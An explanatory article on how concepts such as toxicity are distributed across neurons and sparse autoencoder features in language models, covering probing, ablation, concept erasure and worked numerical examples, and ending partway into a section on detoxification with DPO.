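# How concepts such as toxicity are distributed across neurons and sparse features in language models

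## What does it mean for a concept to be spread across neurons or held in one feature?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and the field of interpretability tries to work out what those numbers represent. A concept such as toxicity has to affect some of them, or the model would treat an insult and a compliment alike. How many it affects depends on the units a researcher uses to describe them. Toxicity can involve thousands of the model's own units, usually called neurons, but only a handful of sparse features, which are units that a second network learns afterwards. Both counts describe the same model, so comparing them requires precise definitions of a neuron, a concept and a feature.

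### Inside a transformer layer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers of the same design. The model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward layer"), which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the token's vector. Both add to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the total after layer $i$ as

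$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP block, and $r^{(0)}$ is the vector the token started with. After the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The MLP block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the longer vector, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Leaving out constant terms, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, rewrite all this as a sum:

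$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} h_i v_i$$

Here $x \cdot k_i$ measures how far the incoming vector $x$ points along a fixed vector $k_i$. The function $f$ converts that into an activation $h_i$. One example of $f$ is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The block then adds another fixed vector, $v_i$, scaled by $h_i$. The names "key" for $k_i$ and "value" for $v_i$ come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats the block as a kind of lookup table.

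The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, 768 numbers in the residual stream and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this four-to-one ratio of neurons to residual stream numbers as typical. To see what a neuron contributes, Geva and colleagues checked which vocabulary tokens its value vector makes more probable. One value vector in GPT-2 raises the probability of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another does the same for "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds".

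Newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 use a gated design, in which $h_i$ is the product of two numbers computed from $x$, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A negative activation adds a multiple of $-v_i$. Some researchers therefore study a neuron's positive and negative activations, or "poles", separately.

### Three things called neurons

Papers apply the word "neuron" to three different sets of numbers.

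| Quantity | Coordinates per layer in small GPT-2 | Does a nonlinearity act on each coordinate separately? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations (the $h_i$) | 3,072 | Yes |
| MLP outputs (the finished sum) | 768 | No |
| Residual dimensions | 768 | No |

The choice of which activations to treat as neurons can determine a result. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work comparing neurons with learned features used the MLP outputs as its neurons.

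MLP activations have the best claim to the name "neuron", because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. If two hidden units hold 3 and −1, a ReLU keeps the 3 and turns the −1 into 0. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same pair reads about 1.41 and −2.83. Applying the ReLU there and turning the axes back gives 1 and 1 instead of 3 and 0, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and typically reserves the word "neuron" for its directions. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align concepts with single units, but doesn't guarantee it.

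We have no such reason to expect a concept to line up with a single dimension of the residual stream. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation $M$, and every matrix that reads from it by $M^{-1}$, the two cancel. The model makes the same predictions, although each coordinate now holds something different. The same argument applies to MLP outputs, because they enter the stream without passing through a nonlinearity.

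Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reason in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that if the axes are arbitrary, a feature will put roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude on each of the $d$ coordinates. With 768 coordinates, that is under 4 percent each. So even if a model represented toxicity along a single direction, a researcher who inspected the residual dimensions one by one would find it spread thinly over all of them.

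Trained models depart from this picture. In a 200-million-parameter transformer, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 residual dimensions, out of 1,280, with extreme values that would not appear if the axes were arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each coordinate separately. The follow-up *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* found that the effect disappeared when a 12-million-parameter model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Residual dimensions are therefore not perfectly interchangeable in practice, but this side effect of the optimizer gives little reason to expect one of them to represent toxicity.

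### Toxicity as a label on text

"Concept" is harder to define than "neuron". Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and did not commit firmly to any of them. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by treating a concept as a label on text. They collect passages with and without the label and look for differences inside the model. Any labelling mistakes then become part of the concept.

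Many toxicity labels originate with Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Its best-known dataset consists of comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, a comment counts as toxic if most of its annotators marked it as toxic. It can also have five narrower labels: severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack.

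Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) labelled the text in *RealToxicityPrompts* automatically. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half to make a prompt and a continuation. They then scored both halves with the Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier. In Perspective, toxicity means a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the sort that makes people leave a discussion. The score works as a probability, and about 22,000 of the prompts are toxic at the paper's threshold of 0.5.

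RealToxicityPrompts is mainly a test of the text models generate. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a researcher gives the model a prompt and scores the toxicity of its continuation. The prompt and continuation can differ a good deal in toxicity. When Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt from GPT-2, even non-toxic prompts had a 48 percent chance of producing at least one toxic continuation. So a unit that tracks toxicity in a model's input does not necessarily cause the model to generate toxic text.

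The other tool that recurs in this literature is Unitary's *Detoxify* (2020), a classifier with three trained models, one for each of three Jigsaw competitions. The original model is BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned on the Wikipedia comments from the first competition, according to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*. Detoxify estimates whether Jigsaw's annotators would have applied the toxicity label, rather than using a definition of its own, and the user chooses the cut-off.

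Gehman and colleagues warn that automatic toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and slurs, and that they overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". When three of them judged samples by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88 percent of web documents and 80 percent of passages written by GPT-2. That is good enough for many purposes, but a "toxicity neuron" found with such labels could easily be one that responds to profanity instead.

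### Polysemanticity and superposition

Even in a privileged basis, a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

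A concept is distributed when many neurons take part in it, and a neuron is polysemantic when it takes part in more than one concept. Neither property implies the other. If a model devoted 500 neurons to toxicity and used them for nothing else, the concept would be distributed, but none of those neurons would be polysemantic. If a single neuron handled both toxicity and Korean, and no other neuron handled either, that neuron would be polysemantic, but neither concept would be distributed.

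Something close to the first situation occurs in real models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, but they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Their method also shows how a neuron can look less consistent than it is. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it adds the token "John" in both cases.

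The leading explanation of polysemanticity has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces make this feasible, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to squeeze five invented features into two dimensions and then recover them:

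$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

When the features were present on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network also began to store the other three. Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, but rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU with a negative $b$ sets small amounts of interference to zero.

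Superposition is only a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity observed in neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes. Two features might be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two available neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that can only be on or off. It has four equally likely features to represent, which never occur together and which each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss drops to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron.

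Researchers disagree about how much superposition real language models contain and where it occurs. Some overlap in the residual stream looks unavoidable because GPT-2 small's 36,864 value vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons, arguing that there is less need for it there and that the interference would be too harmful.

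Estimates of how interpretable individual neurons are have risen sharply. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model, but the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons (under 2 percent). In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Better tools and newer models account for some of that gap, and differences in definition probably account for some too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron is judged monosemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron that responds to both threats and insults is monosemantic under Jigsaw's broad toxicity label but polysemantic under its narrower ones.

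### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts do overlap, one remedy is to learn a new set of axes with room for all of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model for this purpose. It can work on MLP activations or on the residual stream. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature activations,

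$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $f_i$ is the activation of one sparse feature, or latent, and $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to it. The decoder has the same form as the MLP block, a sum of fixed vectors weighted by activations. But the model acquired its value vectors by learning to predict text, whereas the SAE acquires its directions by learning to copy activations with few features at a time. Its training minimises, on average over many tokens,

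$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, the sum penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, training could lower the second penalty without making fewer features active, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match.

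An SAE's width $F$ is its number of features, usually far more than the length of $x$. Its L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token. For the widest SAE, that is less than one in 100,000 of its features, although 65 percent of them were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

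With this loss, $\lambda$ controls L0 only indirectly. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty and made the encoder keep only the $k$ largest activations, so choosing $k$ sets L0 directly. They scaled this TopK design to 16 million features on GPT-4, and 7 percent of those features were dead.

None of these SAEs reconstructs the model's activations exactly. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A claim that a small set of features holds a concept therefore applies only to the part of the activations that the SAE reconstructs. MLP neurons have no reconstruction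 error because they are part of the model itself.

L0 also does not measure how many features a concept uses, because it counts every feature active on a token. A token in a toxic comment has a grammatical role, a topic and a language, and the active features represent these as well as toxicity. The number that represent toxicity depends on the counting rule and on whether the SAE has split the concept into several narrower features.

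## How do researchers count the dimensions a concept uses?

Researchers count a concept's dimensions in four main ways: how many a classifier needs to recognise the concept, how many they must delete before a newly trained classifier fails, how many they must switch off before the model behaves differently, and how many directions they must remove before every linear classifier fails. These counts can differ greatly for the same concept in the same layer, even when every measurement is perfect. A made-up example shows why.

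### A concept spread evenly over 100 neurons

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and half of the texts it processes are toxic. On non-toxic text, each neuron's activation follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On toxic text, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is still 1. The neurons vary independently of each other.

The best way to classify a text from one neuron's activation is to call it toxic when the activation is above 0.2, halfway between the two averages. That threshold is 0.2 standard deviations from each average, so the guess is right with probability Φ(0.2) = 57.9 percent, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations above its centre.

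Adding up several neurons works better. For the sum of $k$ neurons, the toxic and non-toxic averages are $0.4k$ apart, but the standard deviation is only $\sqrt{k}$, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The halfway threshold is now $0.2k/\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations from each average, which gives

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = \Phi(0.2\sqrt{k})$$

Together, the layer's 100 neurons identify toxic text with an accuracy of Φ(2) = 97.7 percent, although each neuron alone is barely better than chance.

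### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only $k$ dimensions, and researchers count a concept's dimensions by finding the smallest $k$ that reaches a chosen accuracy. In the example, 90 percent accuracy requires $0.2\sqrt{k} \geq 1.2816$, so $k$ must be at least 41.06 and the probe needs 42 neurons. The count depends heavily on the chosen accuracy, since 80 percent takes 18 neurons and 95 percent takes 68.

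All neurons in the example are equally useful, so any 42 will do. In a real model, the researcher has to find the best ones, and trying every combination is impossible. A single layer of GPT-2 small has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible sets of ten MLP neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe several shortcuts. One is to rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the concept. Another is to train a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain, and repeat. For small $k$, they also used an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best set among the candidates it is given. After selecting neurons by any of these methods, they trained a new probe on those neurons alone.

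Gurnee and colleagues applied this to more than 100 properties of text in seven models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties, such as whether a text is in French, needed only one neuron. For the phrase "social security", they found three neurons that each also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of the three separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations.

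A count above one does not prove superposition, however. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a concept like "living female soccer player". A model could represent it with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. A probe would need all three neurons, even though each has a single clear meaning.

The method works equally well on sparse features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used probes on 1 to 15 SAE features to predict the first letter of a word. When adding one more feature sharply raised a probe's score, Chanin and colleagues took this as a sign that the SAE had split the concept. One SAE, for example, had separate features for capital and lower-case L. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, explained in a later section, also measures how much of a concept a single feature carries.

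### Deleting neurons and retraining

Neurons other than the 42 that a sparse probe uses may also carry the concept. If a researcher deletes those 42, a frozen probe, which keeps its old weights, receives no information and its accuracy drops to 50 percent. But a retrained probe, which is trained afresh on the other 58 neurons, reaches Φ(0.2√58) = 93.6 percent, higher than the original probe's accuracy before the deletion.

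To count how many neurons carry the concept redundantly, researchers can delete neurons until a probe retrained on the rest fails. If failure means less than 60 percent accuracy, the example requires 99 deletions, because a probe on two remaining neurons still reaches Φ(0.2√2) = 61.1 percent. That is more than twice the 42 neurons that are enough to recognise toxicity with 90 percent accuracy.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, a test of which inputs matter to a network. It also noted that if a set of variables is completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. For example, if 100 neurons were exact copies of one perfect toxicity detector, a sparse probe would need only one neuron, but researchers would have to delete all 100 before accuracy fell.

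The difference between frozen and retrained probes is large in real models too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters represent the language of a maths problem. They removed ten directions from the residual stream, rather than single neurons, choosing directions that captured the differences between eleven languages. In three of the models, a frozen probe's accuracy fell to between 24 and 36 percent, while retrained probes stayed above 99.7 percent in every setting. A researcher who used only the frozen probe might have concluded that the ten directions held most of the information about language.

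### Ablation and changes in behaviour

A probe shows what information is available in the activations, but the model might not use it. For example, Gurnee and colleagues set a neuron that responds to French to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting French text. The loss rose by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, although the larger model also had a neuron that identified French.

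To count the neurons behind a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the model. In ablation, they set chosen neurons to a fixed value, either zero (zero ablation) or each neuron's average activation over a dataset (mean ablation). In activation patching, they replace each neuron's activation with its activation on another input.

Arora and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement this way. After "The parents", a model should score "are" higher than "is", so they measured the difference between the two words' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. They ranked the neurons with two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and RelP. They then kept the top-ranked neurons active, set all the others to their average activations, and checked how much of the logit difference remained. They also did the reverse, ablating the top-ranked neurons and keeping the rest.

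Let $C$ be the chosen set of neurons, $\bar{C}$ all the others, $M$ the whole model, and $\varnothing$ the model with every neuron ablated. If $m$ is the average logit difference when only the neurons in brackets are active, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

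A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the behaviour disappears without it. (Lower completeness is better, despite the name.) Researchers need both measures because, if a model has two identical mechanisms for the same behaviour, a set containing only one of them could still score well on faithfulness.

In the 100-neuron example, suppose the later layers just add up the activations, and let $m$ be how much higher the total is on toxic text than on non-toxic text. Then $m$ is $100 \times 0.4 = 40$ for the full model, 0 for the fully ablated model, and $0.4k$ with $k$ active neurons. Faithfulness is therefore $k/100$ and completeness is $1 - k/100$. The 42 neurons that were enough for a 90 percent accurate probe have a faithfulness of only 0.42, and it takes 90 neurons to reach 0.9.

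The count depends on the metric. Suppose the model flags a text whenever the total is above 20, and the metric is how often this yes-or-no decision is right. With 42 neurons active and the other 58 set to their averages, the decision is still right 90 percent of the time.

Comparing counts from these experiments also requires care because their units can differ. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, whereas a probe on one token's activations does not make this distinction.

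### Projecting out directions

Probing and ablating neurons both take the model's own axes as given. Researchers can also remove a direction that involves many neurons at once. If $w$ is a direction of length 1, projecting it out means replacing each activation vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

In the example, the toxic average differs from the non-toxic average by 0.4 in every neuron, so the right direction is $w = (0.1, 0.1, \ldots, 0.1)$. Projecting it out subtracts the mean of all 100 activations from each neuron. Toxic and non-toxic text then have the same average in every neuron. Their random variation was already identical, so removing this one direction leaves no classifier able to beat chance, which took 99 deletions before.

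We can also rotate the axes so that one of them lies along $w$. On that axis the two averages are $100 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 4$ standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them gives an accuracy of Φ(2) = 97.7 percent. The rotation doesn't change the information in the layer, but it puts all the information about the concept on one axis and none on the other 99.

| What is counted | Original neurons | After rotation |
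|---|---|---|
| Dimensions a probe needs for 90% accuracy | 42 | 1 |
| Deletions before a retrained probe falls below 60% | 99 | 1 |
| Ablations to remove 90% of the model's response | 90 | 1 |
| Directions to project out before linear probes fail | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the last row has little to do with how the example was set up. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation vector. A linear probe's average output on a class equals its output on the class average. If the averages are the same, the probe gives the same output for every class on average, and any variation around that output can only increase the expected loss. (This holds for convex loss functions, which include the usual ones for training probes.)

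For a yes-or-no concept such as toxicity, the only difference to remove is the one between the model's average activations on toxic and non-toxic text. Removing one direction is therefore always enough to stop every linear probe from detecting the concept, however many neurons are involved, so this result doesn't show how concentrated toxicity is in a model.

The simplest way to equalise the averages is mean projection, which projects out the difference between them. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", does the same job with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations:

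$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that differs between classes, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) confirms that LEACE removes at most one direction for a binary concept.

The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the averages. Punglia and colleagues fitted their ten directions on one set of maths problems and tested them on another, which probably helps explain why the language was still so easy to detect. A nonlinear probe may also succeed when the averages match exactly.

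An older procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), gives much larger counts. A researcher trains a linear probe, projects out the direction it uses, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until a new probe fails to predict the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues developed INLP in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove gender information from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had dropped from 100 to 49.3 percent, though a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of directions span the gender subspace.

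*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) achieved the same result on the same kind of embeddings with one mean projection, where INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. INLP had also changed the embeddings in other ways, and adding random projections after the mean projection reproduced those changes. Many of INLP's extra directions therefore behaved as if they had little to do with gender.

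*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows that methods can disagree sharply within one study. It tested whether five language models represent the correctness of an answer, and measured probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one direction, found by searching for the most damaging projection, lowered the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

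Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, explain mathematically how INLP can overcount. A small version of their argument uses two neurons. Let $S$ and $N$ be independent random numbers from the same bell curve, with the concept present when $S$ is positive. Neuron A's activation is $S + N$ and neuron B's is $N$. The best linear probe computes A − B, which equals $S$, so it is always right. INLP projects out that direction, leaving only A + B, which equals $S + 2N$. This still contains some of $S$, so a second probe is right 64.8 percent of the time, and INLP has to remove a second direction. Deleting neuron A would have been enough, because B contains no information about the concept.

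If A had contained $S$ alone, INLP would have stopped after one round. Mixing in $N$ loses no information, since subtracting B recovers $S$ exactly, but it doubles the count. Jin and colleagues ran a larger test with a concept that needed two of eight dimensions. The INLP-style count was two when the axes were perpendicular, but eight in all 200 skewed versions they tried. An INLP count therefore depends on the coordinates and the procedure as well as the concept.

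### Ranking, pooling and correlation

When neurons are not equally useful, a poor ranking makes a concept look more spread out than it is, because the probe adds weaker neurons before more useful ones. In the two-neuron example, any ranking based on average activations would put B last, since B's average doesn't depend on the concept. But adding B to A raises accuracy from 75 to 100 percent, because B cancels the noise.

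Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings of residual dimensions (which they call neurons) across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT. In some combinations, one type of probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another type with its own best-first ranking. So high accuracy with a small number $k$ of dimensions can come from a strong probe rather than a good ranking.

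They also found that the best ranking for probing was not the best for changing the model's predictions. Ranking dimensions by the difference in averages did not excel in the probing tests, but it was better at selecting dimensions that the model used. A researcher who ablates a probe's top-ranked neurons may therefore overestimate how many neurons are needed to change the model's behaviour.

Averaging activations over a whole text has an even larger effect. Gurnee and colleagues do this for properties such as language, which apply to a passage rather than a single token. Suppose the texts in the 100-neuron example are 25 tokens long, with the same 0.4 shift on each token and independent variation between tokens. Averaging divides the standard deviation by five, so one neuron gives Φ(1) = 84.1 percent and two give 92.1 percent. The number needed for 90 percent falls from 42 to 2 without any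 change to the model, so counts from single tokens can't be compared with counts from averaged passages.

Real neurons are also correlated. If every pair of neurons in the example had a correlation of 0.1 in its random variation, less of the noise would cancel:

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + 0.1(k-1)}}\right)$$

Ten neurons would give 67.7 percent accuracy, and all 100 only 72.8 percent. Every neuron would carry the same shift as before, but a graph of accuracy against $k$ would level off early, and readers could easily conclude that a few neurons hold the concept. Correlation can therefore make an evenly distributed concept look concentrated. It can also make an INLP count too large, as with neurons A and B.

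### Zero ablation, mean ablation and unusual activations

The value that replaces a neuron's activation can matter as much as the choice of neuron. Suppose we ablate half of the neurons in the model that flags a text when the 100 activations add up to more than 20. With mean ablation, each ablated neuron contributes 0.2, and the model is right Φ(0.2√50) = 92.1 percent of the time. With zero ablation, the total on toxic text averages exactly 20, so the model misses half of the toxic texts and its accuracy drops to 74.9 percent. The surviving neurons carry the same information in both cases, but zero ablation lowers the total while the threshold stays at 20.

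Arora and colleagues warn that zero ablation can also produce activations the model doesn't normally encounter. If a neuron's activation is usually near 3, zero is an extreme value, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the concept. Mean ablation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, its average of 5 never occurs. Patching uses activations that did occur, but mixing activations from two inputs can still produce a combination that no single input would.

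Zero is a more natural replacement value for SAE features because most of them are inactive on any given token. Experiments that zero features are therefore hard to compare with experiments that zero neurons, because zero may be a much more unusual value for a neuron.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later layers may compensate for the damage, an effect known as self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might have explained the effect.

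In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, and found that models from several families compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The compensation varied a great deal between prompts and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes overshot. Part of it came from the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream, so the remaining contributions can grow when ablation changes the stream's size. Another part came from a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the ablated head and do so less once it is gone.

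*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the intact model already has a fixed capacity to compensate and that ablation only exposes it, although the word "repair" may suggest that the model detects damage and responds to it. Compensation distorts the count under either explanation. If later layers made up for half of every loss in the 100-neuron example, ablating all 100 neurons would remove only half of the model's response, and no number of ablations would remove 90 percent of it.

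Ranking components by ablating them one at a time can miss backup components, which can look weak while the main circuit is intact. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by first removing the main circuit for a behaviour and then looking for components that have become important in its absence.

Joint ablation also reveals ordinary redundancy, where several neurons already have the same effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 subsets of a group of six neurons, with most other MLP neurons in their layers switched off. It measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. Removing one influential neuron from the group barely changed the predictions. Removing it together with a second gave a divergence of 0.65, and removing a third raised this to 2.20. In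 another group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would have identified the key neuron in the copying group but greatly underestimated the importance of the redundant ones.

### Comparison with random sets

Any of these counts can mislead without a comparison to randomly chosen dimensions. In the 100-neuron example, a researcher could rank the neurons, find that the top 42 reach 90 percent, and conclude that those 42 neurons store toxicity, even though any other 42 would have reached 90 percent too.

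*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) found a similar pattern in Llama2-7B. It ranked the model's 352,256 MLP neurons by how well they indicated each of several language skills, then trained probes on successive sets of 64 neurons. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked sets beat the random baseline. A small set that performs well is evidence of concentration only if other sets of the same size perform much worse.

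Removal experiments need a random control for a different reason: removing enough of anything will damage a model. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed information about grammatical relations between words from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. INLP used 779 projections and cut accuracy from 94.1 to 8.7 percent, but 779 random projections cut it further, to 4.7 percent. BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so that many random projections leave essentially nothing for the model to use. The drop under INLP is therefore not strong evidence that BERT relies on grammar.

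Mean projection needed to remove only 41 directions for the same task. This reduced accuracy to 79.5 percent, whereas removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0 percent. Mean projection's effect is much smaller, but it is better evidence that BERT uses grammatical information, because removing the same number of random directions can't account for it.

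## How many neurons carry toxicity in an ordinary model?

The best-known estimates come from research on how training makes a model less toxic. Researchers compare the model before and after training, find the neurons that behave differently, and infer which ones matter for toxicity. For GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, estimates range from 128 neurons to more than half of the model's MLP neurons.

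### Preference training and 128 toxic neurons

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, 4,096 in each of its 24 layers. To find the toxic ones, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear probe on Jigsaw comments, using the last layer of the residual stream averaged over each comment. The probe's weights form a direction $w$ in the residual stream. They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to $w$. One of these, in layer 19, makes swearwords more probable, and another, in layer 12, makes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" more probable.

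Next they trained the model to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred continuation $y^+$ and a rejected continuation $y^-$. For any continuation, let

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original. So $r$ is positive if training has made the continuation more probable. DPO minimises

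$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start both values of $r$ are zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one, and flattens out once the gap is large, so pairs that the model already ranks firmly have little further effect on its weights.

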